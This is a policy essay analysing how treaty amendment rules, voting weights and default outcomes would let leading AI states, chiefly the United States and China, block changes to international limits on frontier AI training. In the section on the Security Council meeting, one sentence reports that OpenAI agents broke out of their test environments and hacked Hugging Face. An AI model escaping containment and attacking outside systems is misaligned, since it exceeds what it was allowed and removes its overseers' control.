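# The veto power of leading AI states over changes to international AI agreements

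## What AI agreements exist and which states lead

Most international agreements eventually need changing, and a state has a veto if it can block a change that the other members want. This issue is pressing for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them, because a limit that fits this year's models may not cover next year's. Most of that work takes place in the United States and, behind it, China. Both are leading states, meaning that a large share of frontier developers and computing power is on their territory.

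Suppose forty states have a treaty that caps the computing power a developer may use to train one AI model. Better methods then let developers reach the same abilities with a tenth of the computing power, so the cap no longer covers the models its drafters meant to restrict. Thirty-nine of the governments want to lower the cap, but the fortieth, which has more AI computing power than all the others combined, refuses.

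Whether the thirty-nine can go ahead depends first on the treaty. Some treaties require every party's consent to any change, in which case the thirty-nine could not go ahead. Others let a two-thirds majority adopt a change, but it ordinarily binds only the states that accept it. The lower cap would then apply in thirty-nine countries with modest computing power and would not cover the largest training runs. The majority might not hold a vote if it expects to achieve so little.

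### How a treaty changes, and where a state can stop it

An amendment, which is a formal change to a treaty's text, usually goes through four stages. First, someone with the right to do so, most often a party to the treaty, proposes a new text. The states then adopt it, settling the wording by a vote or by consensus (no participating state formally objects). Adoption doesn't yet bind any state, so each government must still ratify the amendment by giving its state's binding consent, and most need some approval at home first. Finally, the amendment enters into force once the number of states required by the treaty have consented.

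A reluctant state can resist at any of these points by keeping a proposal off the agenda, voting against it, objecting when the chair asks for consensus, or never ratifying. Its resistance may not stop the other states, so it helps to distinguish two kinds of power.

A state has a formal veto when an agreement's rules let it block a decision alone. The best-known example is the veto held by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include the United States and China. A state has a de facto veto when it can block a decision or make it ineffective without any such right, by staying out of the agreement, leaving it, or pressuring other governments into dropping the proposal.

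States with no influence in AI can hold formal rights over AI agreements. San Marino, which has no frontier AI developers, has signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI. An amendment to the convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so San Marino will have a formal veto over amendments if it ratifies. The United States could have a de facto veto even over a treaty it never joined.

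A de facto veto is much harder to establish than a formal one, which is written into the treaty text. If a proposal fails after the United States objects, the objection may have caused the failure, or the other governments may have had little interest in the proposal and welcomed an excuse to drop it. Attributing the result to the leading state requires some reason to think the others would have gone ahead without the objection.

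### What exists in December 2026

No existing agreement binds frontier AI development worldwide. Current arrangements consist of a treaty that is not yet in force, two new UN bodies that cannot make rules, and a growing number of declarations and partnerships. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), covers most of them.

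| Agreement or body | Membership | Legal force | Part of the leading states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | 21 signatories, one ratification | Treaty, not in force | US signed but has not ratified; China outside |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts | None; it reports on evidence | Experts sit on it, not governments |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states | None; a forum for discussion | Both belong |
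| AI summit declarations (since 2023) | Differs from summit to summit | Political statements | Differs; the US declined to sign in Paris in 2025 |
| Pax Silica declaration (December 2025) | 24 signatories | Non-binding | US leads; China outside |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | 29 signatories | Agreement to found an organisation | China proposed it |
| US–China AI dialogue (September 2026) | Two states | Political understanding | Both |

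The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 European states that works mainly on human rights and is separate from the European Union. In a June notice on the signature of Albania, the 21st signatory, the Council of Europe (2026) described its convention as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, listed the same 21 signatories in late October 2026. They include Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel and the United States, which signed on the opening day, 5 September 2024.

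Of the 21, only the European Union has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe, 2024). The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from countries that are, such as Norway or Ukraine. The convention then enters into force at the start of the month after a three-month waiting period. If all four ratifications had arrived in December 2026, it would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

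That is slow compared with the pace of AI development. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel estimated in its first report, in July 2026, that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling every four to seven months. If that pace held throughout, they doubled about four to seven times in the 27 months after the convention opened for signature. Amendments that need new ratifications would face a similar delay, even if no state resisted.

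The Council of Europe's convention would also do little about frontier development once in force. Article 3 excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, such as training a new model, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party must address the risks from private companies, which do most frontier work, but it can do so either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will work through its own AI Act. A government that wanted to cap training runs would need a new instrument, because the convention contains very little that it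 could amend for that purpose.

China took no part in drafting the convention, so it can join only if it is invited after the convention enters into force, and every existing party must agree to the invitation.

The two UN bodies have wider membership but no legal force. The General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States took part at working level, through a senior adviser from the White House science office. The scientific panel, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, presented its report there. The chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they believed these would politicise the evidence. The panel currently has a three-year remit, and the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue will need a new mandate to continue after that,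 which gives its opponents a chance to block it that they would not have with a permanent body.

Summits have regularly produced declarations on AI since the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, but none of these declarations creates legal duties. The Group of Seven (G7), a group of rich democracies, adopted nine declarations at Évian in France in June 2026, including one on a safer digital space for minors. The leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's own reporting framework for AI, in their texts, although ministers had updated it the month before. A state that dislikes such a declaration can decline to sign it, or sign it and do nothing, so it hardly needs a veto.

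AI partnerships are divided between the two leading states, the United States and China. Pax Silica is a US State Department initiative on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including the EU and Germany, joined it at a meeting in June 2026, where the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. A month later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Chinese Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organization in 2025, and Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

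On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the arrangement as a narrow deal on AI incidents. That seems right, since talking about accidents falls far short of agreeing on what developers may build.

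### Who holds the computing power

According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the UN panel's July 2026 report, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries.

In the case of the forty states, if the United States refused a lower cap, the cap could cover at most a quarter of that computing power, and only if China and all the rest accepted it. If China alone refused, the cap could cover about 85%. By this measure, an American refusal does far more damage. But percentages can mislead here, because the other states care whether the refusing country has enough computing power to do what the cap forbids. Fifteen per cent of a very large total may well be enough to train a frontier model, in which case a Chinese refusal would also defeat the cap's purpose. Even a thin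 bilateral dialogue deserves attention because its two members have about 90% of the computing power between them.

The shares are rough and cover only the 500 largest machines. Counting machines also doesn't show who uses them, because a developer in one country can rent capacity in another. The shares do show that the United States is well ahead, but they are too coarse to calculate precisely what a treaty without it would cover.

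Politicians tend to describe the gap between the best American and Chinese models loosely. Trump, arguing that America must win a race, told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States leads China "by a lot", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. Shares of computing power don't measure the gap either, because a country with a fifth of its rival's computing power might still stay close if its developers concentrate it on a few models or learn quickly from published work.

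How much a lag matters depends on how fast the field is moving. If abilities double every *d* months, a country that trails by *m* months is behind by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*). With a hypothetical lag of six months and the panel's doubling times of four to seven months, the leader's agents could handle software tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as large as the follower's. When the gap is small, either country has an effective veto over a limit, because frontier work would continue in the country that refused it. A large gap gives the follower its own reason to refuse, since a cap at today's level might lock in its rival's lead.

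### What Washington and Beijing have said

Both governments set out their positions on 23 September 2026 at a Security Council meeting convened by France. It was the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including the loss of human control. Two months earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face.

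Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", the Turkish broadcaster A News reported. ("Superintelligence" is Trump's preferred word for AI in general.) Kratsios added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". He saw no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures, and he told the other governments to regulate for their own people, as American legislators would for theirs.

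He did not reject dialogue as such. His government leads Pax Silica and agreed to the incident channel with China two days after the speech. Neither arrangement limits what an American developer may train. If the statement means what it appears to mean, the United States would refuse the lower cap in the case of the forty states, and would probably have refused the original treaty.

At the same meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked "certain major Powers" for trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly and said that technology giants should "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. The month before, he had promised that China would work through the United Nations on major questions about the future of AI governance (China Daily, 2026). In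 a later debate on maritime security, on 30 October, he backed a UN role in governing emerging technologies and an equal part for developing countries in writing the rules, according to El Balad's *الصين تحذر من مخاطر إساءة استخدام التقنيات الناشئة على الأمن البحري*. On 24 November he called on states to support the UN as the "main channel for global technology governance", in the words of Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

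China's statements are decent evidence that it would join talks on a cap on AI training, but weak evidence that it would accept one. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China only as "not opposed" to international oversight within a UN framework. Fu's November speech also defended every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes and warned against stretching the idea of national security and erecting technological barriers. A government could cite each of those principles against a cap on training. Backing the UN also commits Beijing to little, because General Assembly resolutions on AI do not bind states and China can veto any binding measure in the Security Council.

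The American position has changed considerably since September 2024, when the United States, under President Biden, signed the Council of Europe's convention on the day it opened. Two years later, under a different president, Kratsios told the Security Council that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk.

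## How treaty amendment rules give a state a veto

Whether a state can block an amendment depends first on the treaty's amendment clause. If there is none, the default rules come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how states make, change and end treaties. China is a party to the convention. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, though it accepts many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

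### When a treaty has no amendment clause

Under Article 39 of the Convention, the parties to a treaty may amend it by agreement. *Article 39*, a chapter in a Springer commentary, calls the provision vague and says it is mainly useful for treaties between two states. Both states must consent to an amendment, so each has a veto. If the dialogue between Washington and Beijing produced a treaty on AI, either government could block amendments to it.

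Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers treaties with more than two parties. All parties must be notified of a proposed amendment, and each may help decide what to do about it and negotiate the new text. No party has a right to stop the amendment, but the amending agreement binds only the states that join it, because it is legally a new treaty and requires each state's consent.

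Two versions of the treaty can therefore apply at once. If thirty-nine of the forty states ratify the lower cap on training, they owe one another the lower cap, while the old cap still applies between each of them and the fortieth. The fortieth state's refusal exempts it from the lower cap but does not stop the others from adopting it. A state that joins later is bound by the new text towards the thirty-nine and by the old text towards the fortieth, unless it declares otherwise.

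Careless drafting could give the holdout more than that. The Convention's ordinary rules on entry into force also apply to amendments, and under Article 24 a treaty with no entry-into-force clause takes effect only when every state that negotiated it has consented to be bound. If the amendment had no such clause, and the fortieth state helped to draw it up and adopt it but then declined to ratify, the lower cap would bind nobody. Drafters avoid this by specifying how many ratifications are needed.

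Some parties may also change a treaty only among themselves. *Article 39. General rule regarding the amendment of treaties*, another commentary on the provision, calls this modification, whereas an amendment is meant for all the parties. It adds that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Article 41 allows modification if the treaty provides for it. It also allows modification that the treaty does not prohibit, as long as the change does not affect the other parties' rights and burdens or defeat the purpose of the treaty as a whole. The parties making the change normally have to notify the others.

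These conditions favour states that want stricter rules. Thirty-nine states could probably agree on a lower cap among themselves, since they would be restricting only themselves. The United States and China could not use Article 41 to raise the cap for themselves, because the other states accepted limits in return for limits on those two. The thirty-nine also could not use Article 41 to cut off the holdout's chip supply if the original treaty had promised every party access to chips.

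### Unanimity

Most large treaties replace these defaults with their own rules, the strictest of which is unanimity. Under Article 28 of the Council of Europe's AI convention, a party, the Conference of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers may propose an amendment. The Committee, made up of the Council's member states, then decides whether to approve it. An approved amendment takes effect 30 days after every party has reported its acceptance.

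The United States has no seat on the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, so it could not vote on the text of an amendment. But if it ratified the AI convention, it could keep any amendment from taking effect by not replying. A party can also block an amendment unintentionally, for example if its parliament never schedules a vote. The Council of Europe's updated data protection convention, known as Convention 108+, has a milder rule that the AI convention lacks. Under that rule, the Committee can decide unanimously that an amendment will take effect after three years unless a party objects.

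Unanimity also gets harder to reach as a treaty grows. If all 21 signatories became parties and each had an independent 95% chance of accepting an amendment, the chance of all of them accepting it would be 0.95²¹, or about 34%. With a hundred parties, it would be about 0.6%. Governments don't decide independently, so these figures are too pessimistic for a popular amendment. Still, a leading state may never need to use its veto, because another party may well have blocked the amendment already.

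The best-known draft of a treaty against superintelligent AI, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, uses the same rule. It accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and set up an agency to enforce the ban. The drafters present it as an illustration and write that they are not well versed in international law.

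Under the treaty's amendment clause, *Article XIV*, any party can propose a change to the main text, but a third of the parties must support considering it and all of them must then accept it. The clause also provides a second route, in which a proposal recommended by the agency's Executive Council counts as approved unless a party rejects it within 90 days. A parliament too busy to act would therefore not hold up the amendment. However, any party, whether San Marino or the United States, could apparently still block it by rejecting it, because the clause contains no further step, such as a vote, to override a rejection.

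### Named states

Other treaties reserve the veto for particular states. Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. With 193 members, that means 129 ratifications, so 65 ordinary members would have to refuse ratification to block an amendment, while one permanent member can block it alone. An amendment that meets these requirements binds every member, including those that voted against it.

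The permanent members have not always used this power when they disliked a proposal. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven seats to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against, Britain and the United States abstained, and only China, whose seat the government in Taipei then held, voted in favour. All five had ratified the amendment by August 1965. Any of them could have stopped it, but a large majority of the world's governments wanted the new seats, and each permanent member evidently decided that it would lose more than it gained by blocking the change.

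The Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons gives more states a veto. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states and every other party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency when the proposal is circulated. The board has 35 seats, so each of some thirty states can block an amendment by voting against it or, later, by not ratifying it. Even if all of them agree, the amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. The parties have never amended the treaty.

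The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives a veto over amendments to both the nuclear-weapon states and the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency's board. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so the first group stays fixed as the technology spreads. Some of the board's seats are reserved for the agency members most advanced in nuclear technology, so the second group can change. An AI treaty that named the United States and China as veto holders would let them keep the veto even if another country overtook them. A rule based on computing power would track the technology better, but it would give governments a strong incentive to dispute how computing power is counted.

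### Weighted votes

The United States can veto changes to the charter of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, even though the amendment rule doesn't name any state. The IMF gives its 191 members votes roughly according to the size of their economies. Ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes, but an amendment needs acceptance by three-fifths of the members with 85% of the votes, so any member with more than 15% can block it. Once accepted, an amendment binds all members, apart from a few protected clauses. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) puts the US share of the votes at 16.49%. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* gives 17.43%, which is probably the US share of financial contributions.

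A state has a veto if it alone holds the blocking share, the smallest number of votes that can stop a proposal. If there are *n* votes in all and a proposal needs *k* of them, the blocking share is *n* − *k* + 1. At the IMF, any country or group with more than 15% of the votes can stop a proposal that needs 85%. No country besides the United States comes close to that share alone. On Petróczy's figures, Japan has 6.14% and China 6.08%. Together with Germany they have 17.53%, enough to block a proposal. China, India, Russia and Brazil together have 13.52%, which is not enough.

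The Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) notes that the United States let its IMF voting share fall over the years to make room for new members while protecting its veto over major decisions. The members made this easier in 1978 by raising the threshold for amendments from 80% to 85%, which lets a state with just over 15% of the votes block one. Changes to the members' quotas, which determine most of their votes, also need 85%, so the United States can veto a reform that would take away its veto. A reform that the IMF's governors approved in 2010 had to wait until Congress agreed to it in December 2015.

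China's share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, while its share of votes in these institutions lagged far behind. Many observers see this as one reason China led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes. The bank's most important decisions need 75% of the votes, so China can veto them alone, as the United States can at the IMF.

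Suppose an AI organisation has ten votes: four for the United States, three for China, two for the European Union, and one for all other states together. If an amendment needs eight votes, the blocking share is three, so either the United States or China can block it alone. If it needs seven, the blocking share is four, so only the United States can.

China could still block an amendment under the seven-vote rule if either of the smaller members joined it. James Coleman, an American sociologist, proposed a measure of this kind of power in 1971. His index of the power to prevent action is the share of all winning coalitions in which a member is critical, meaning that the coalition would fail without it.

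With eight votes needed, only three coalitions win: all four members (ten votes), all but the "others" (nine), and all but the EU (eight). All three would fail if either the United States or China left, so both countries score 1. The EU is critical only in the nine-vote coalition and the others only in the eight-vote one, so each scores 1/3. The table also shows the results when seven or six votes are needed.

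| Votes needed | Blocking share | Who can block alone | Winning coalitions | US | China | EU | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | US, China | 3 of 16 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 7 | 4 | US | 5 of 16 | 1 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 6 | 5 | Nobody | 7 of 16 | 5/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 |

The column of winning coalitions shows how much harder the vetoes make it to pass an amendment. Of the sixteen possible combinations of members in favour, counting the one in which nobody is, three pass an amendment under the eight-vote rule and seven under the six-vote rule. Petróczy runs the same calculation for the IMF and finds that about 26% of all combinations would win at a threshold of 58%, and about 20% at 60%. At 85% the share is far smaller.

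A score of exactly 1 means that a state can block alone, but a score just below 1 can be misleading. Petróczy calculates a related measure, the Banzhaf index, which is each member's share of all members' critical positions. The United States has 23.26% at the IMF's 50% threshold but 2.91% at the 85% threshold, the same as Japan, China and Germany, even though only the United States has a veto there.

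This happens because the Banzhaf index treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely. Most combinations that reach 85% only just reach it, so almost any sizeable member could defeat them by switching to no. Coleman's measure has the same weakness. Because the United States is critical in every winning coalition at 85%, a country's Coleman score is its Banzhaf figure divided by the American one. Japan scores almost 1 and Brazil about 0.89, even though Brazil has 2.22% of the votes and cannot block an amendment alone. Nearly all members usually want an amendment by the time it reaches a vote, so a state's power to stop it depends on whether it holds a blocking share. Coleman's index is more useful for measuring how much influence a state keeps after it loses its veto.

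The result also depends on how votes are allocated, and governments would fight over that before they discussed any threshold. If votes followed shares of computing power, about 75% for the United States and 15% for China, the United States could block anything that needed more than 25% of the votes. China could block alone only if the threshold were above 85%. China would be very unlikely to accept that allocation, and other states would have even less reason to accept it.

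### Majorities that bind everyone

Under Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, no single state can veto changes to the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of the parties voting can adopt the change, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The change binds every party without ratification, normally six months after notification.

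A party to the Montreal Protocol that voted against a tighter limit must still comply with it unless it leaves the protocol. The legal basis is still consent, which each government gave when it joined. A large group can still block an adjustment. Developed countries make up about a quarter of the parties, and an adjustment needs a majority of them, so around 25 could stop one in a full vote. The original 1987 version instead required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. That gave the heaviest users extra weight, and the parties replaced it in 1990.

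The parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote on adjustments to its controls, but in practice they have adopted them by consensus. The possibility of a vote probably made consensus easier to reach, because a government that expected to lose had little to gain by holding out. It also helped that producers such as DuPont had come to support controls. The adjustment rule covers only chemicals already listed in the treaty. To add hydrofluorocarbons, a family of chemicals used in cooling, the parties needed a formal amendment in 2016, which binds only the states that ratify it.

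Shipping conventions instead use tacit acceptance, under which an amendment binds a state unless it objects before a deadline. Governments switched to this rule after the 1960 convention on safety at sea proved hard to amend. Amendments to that convention needed explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and those adopted between 1966 and 1973 never took effect, mainly because too few governments replied.

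Under the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt a change to one of the technical annexes. They also set a deadline for objections, at least ten months away. The change goes ahead unless a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object by then. A single party can also opt out of the change by objecting on its own behalf.

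For a leading AI state, a right to opt out could be nearly as good as a veto, though it is much less useful in shipping. A ship has to enter foreign ports, where the authorities can hold it to the new rule even if its own government has opted out. An AI developer can train a model entirely at home, and foreign governments could act only later, for example by restricting sales of the finished product. If an AI treaty copied the tonnage clause but replaced tonnage with computing power, the United States would have a large enough share to block any change for everyone. A state can also resist changes outside the objection procedure. In 2025, the United States used threats to help delay a vote on shipping emissions.

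### Two procedures in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Some treaties have one amendment rule for the main text and another for technical details. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the clearest case and probably the closest model for an AI treaty. Its main text bans chemical weapons, and an annex contains three lists, or schedules, of chemicals subject to declarations and inspections.

Article XV makes the main text hard to change. A third of the parties must support calling an amendment conference, where a majority of all parties must vote in favour and none may vote against. Once all those that voted in favour have ratified the amendment, it binds every party, including those that abstained or stayed away. Any party can therefore block an amendment by attending and voting no but, unlike under the Council of Europe's rule, not by staying away.

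The schedules can change without ratification. The convention's Executive Council has 90 days to examine a proposal and make a recommendation. If it recommends adoption and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and normally takes effect for all parties 180 days later. If a party objects, the proposal goes to the next session of the Conference of the States Parties, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. A single state can therefore delay a change, but it can't block one unless more than a third of the states voting are opposed.

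The parties first used this procedure for the schedules after the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals to the strictest schedule. Russia, which Britain held responsible for the attack, made its own proposal. In January 2019 the Executive Council recommended the three countries' proposal but could not agree on Russia's. Russia then objected to the three countries' proposal. Both proposals went to the Conference, which adopted them by consensus in November 2019, with Russia's in a reduced form. The four new entries took effect on 7 June 2020.

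Under the main text's rule, Russia could have blocked the change with one negative vote, but it knew that the others could outvote it under the annex procedure. That may be why it settled for having some of its own chemicals on the list, although the record can't show what it would have done under a different rule. Russia also had its own reasons to want the wider list.

### Why leading states would want a veto over annexes

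An AI treaty could follow the same pattern, with the duty to limit training in the main text and the numerical limit in an annex. But even the annex procedure for chemicals would be slow. The Novichok entries took about twenty months, and an unopposed change can take nearly a year if each stage uses its full time. If AI agents' abilities double every four to seven months, they would double about two to three times in that year.

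*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would allow much faster changes. It puts the cap in the main text but lets the agency change it without an amendment. The agency's director-general could lower the cap immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Executive Council would have fifteen members with one vote each, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats but no veto. The Executive Council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by a majority of those voting.

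If all fifteen members voted, it would take eight votes to pass a change and eight to block one, so the five permanent members together would be three votes short of either. If only ten members attended, the minimum for a valid meeting, a change would need six votes to pass, and the five would have just enough votes to block it. The United States could thus veto changes to the treaty's wording, but would have one vote in fifteen on how much computing power its developers may use.

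The United States and China probably wouldn't accept giving up their veto over a training cap. Adding a nerve agent to a schedule does most countries little harm, because few legitimate businesses make it. Lowering a training cap could shut down a country's most valuable projects, so a leading state would care more about the cap than about most of the main text. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly excludes its rules on challenge inspections, which let inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice, from its quick procedure for technical changes. States seem willing to give up their veto over technical details only when changes to those details would do them little harm.

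To limit the risk to the leading states, a treaty might let a council lower the cap by majority vote, but by no more than half in any year, and require an amendment for any larger cut. Each government would then know how far the cap could fall before the next round of talks. But the cap could fall too slowly. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, as in the case of the forty states, halving the cap once a year would take more than three years to offset the gain.

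A framework convention avoids the amendment rule by setting out general duties first and leaving the details to later agreements called protocols. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas think this may be the most workable form for an AI treaty, but they warn that many such conventions have achieved little. They would put firm obligations into the first text wherever states already agree. States do not currently agree on training caps, so these would have to go into a protocol. The willing states could normally adopt it among themselves, and the United States and China could each decline to join.

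## What stays in force when an amendment is blocked

A state that blocks an amendment is left with the default outcome, which is whatever applies if the parties don't agree on a change. Under most of the treaties described so far, the default is the old rule. Drafters can instead make a rule lapse on a fixed date with nothing to replace it, or make a restriction take effect automatically and last until the parties agree on something else. How much a state gains from its veto depends on the default, and under some defaults it may gain almost nothing.

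### What a veto is worth

Suppose an AI treaty's strictness is measured from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a shutdown of frontier development). The leading state wants a 3, another state wants an 8, and both must agree to any change. Each accepts a proposal only if it is closer to its ideal than the default is.

Suppose the present rule is a 4 and stays in force if talks fail. The leading state's ideal is 3, one point away, so it accepts only proposals between 2 and 4. The other state accepts only proposals above 4. No proposal satisfies both, so the rule stays at 4.

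If the treaty lapses to 0 when talks fail, the leading state is three points from its ideal, so it accepts anything between 0 and 6. The other state prefers anything to 0, so deals between 0 and 6 become possible. If the default is instead a shutdown at 10, the leading state accepts anything below 10, but the other state is only two points from its ideal and accepts only deals between 6 and 10.

A state with an ideal of *a* and a default of *q* accepts everything between *q* and 2*a* − *q*, the point equally far from its ideal on the other side. For these two states, the ranges don't overlap if the default is anywhere from 3 to 8. A rule the two negotiated earlier probably lies between those values, so it is likely to stay unchanged.

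The table adds what each state could get by making a final offer that the other can only accept or refuse.

| Default outcome | Deals both accept | If the other state makes the final offer | If the leading state makes the final offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rule) | Between 0 and 6 | Just under 6 | 3 |
| 2 (a weak rule) | Between 2 and 4 | Just under 4 | 3 |
| 4 (the present rule) | None | 4 | 4 |
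| 10 (a shutdown) | Between 6 and 10 | 8 | Just over 6 |

If the leading state had no veto and the others outvoted it, it would end up with an 8, five points from its ideal. With a veto and a default of 4, it is one point away. With a default of 0, the other state can push the outcome to almost 6, which is still about two points closer to the leading state's ideal than it would get without a veto. With a default of 10, the leading state gains nothing from its veto, because the other state can offer an 8 and the leading state will accept it since a shutdown would be worse.

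Romer and Rosenthal (1978) developed this model in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* to explain local budgets in the United States. In the model, an official or committee, called the agenda setter, wants to spend as much as possible and puts a single budget to the voters. If the voters reject it, spending reverts to a level fixed by law, such as zero or the previous year's budget. Romer and Rosenthal prove that if this fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it further can raise the budget that voters approve but never reduce it.

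The table shows the same reversal. When the state that wants strict rules makes the final offer, it gets almost a 6 if the treaty would lapse completely but only a 4 if a weak rule would survive. A government that wants a strict treaty might therefore prefer no fallback rule to a weak one, as long as it controls the proposal and can bear the risk that talks fail.

There is some evidence that real voters respond this way. *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, studies school budgets in Oregon. Before 1987, districts there often had little or no money to spend if voters rejected a budget. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending in dollars. The paper found that this sharply limited the setter's ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

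Governments have more options than voters in a school district. They can make counteroffers, trade favours and return to the same issue for years, all of which Romer and Rosenthal deliberately left out of their model. With the default at 4, the state that wants an 8 might still get a 5 by offering lower tariffs or access to its chip-making equipment. The model still sets a minimum for that offer. Moving from 4 to 5 takes the leading state one point further from its ideal, so the offer must be worth more to it than that point.

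In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) uses the same assumption about distance to compare legislatures. He defines a veto player as anyone who must agree before a change can be made. Adding a veto player can shrink the set of possible deals or leave it unchanged. In the AI example with a default of 0, giving a veto to a third state that wants a 5 changes nothing, because that state accepts every deal that the first two accept. Tsebelis describes a veto player who lies between two others as "absorbed". But a third state that wants a 1 accepts only deals between 0 and 2, so giving it a veto removes two-thirds of the range.

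In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis argues that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows or their preferences move further apart. A review published by the Independent Institute, an American think tank, faults the book for ignoring Romer and Rosenthal. The two models fit together well, since Tsebelis's model identifies the possible deals and theirs predicts which one the proposer will choose.

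### How a fixed training limit loosens

When an amendment is blocked, the old rule stays in force, but this preserves the status quo only if the rule's effect stays the same. A fixed cap on training compute, for example, gets weaker as algorithms improve, because developers can train more capable models without exceeding it.

Suppose algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year. After *t* years, a run at a cap of *C* operations can achieve what would have taken *C* × *g*^*t* operations at the start. With a cap of 10²⁴ operations and a *g* of 3, the largest legal run after two years can achieve what would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ operations at the start, so the cap is nine times as loose. With a *g* of 6, it is 36 times as loose.

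The estimate of 3 comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that campaigns against building superintelligence. The paper relies on a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of language models released from 2012 to 2023. Ho's team estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

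That interval makes a large difference to how long a cap remains useful:

| Yearly gain (*g*) | Basis | Looser after two years | Looser after five years | Time to become ten times as loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Halving every 14 months | 3.3 times | 20 times | 3.9 years |
| 3 | MIRI's figure | 9 times | 243 times | 2.1 years |
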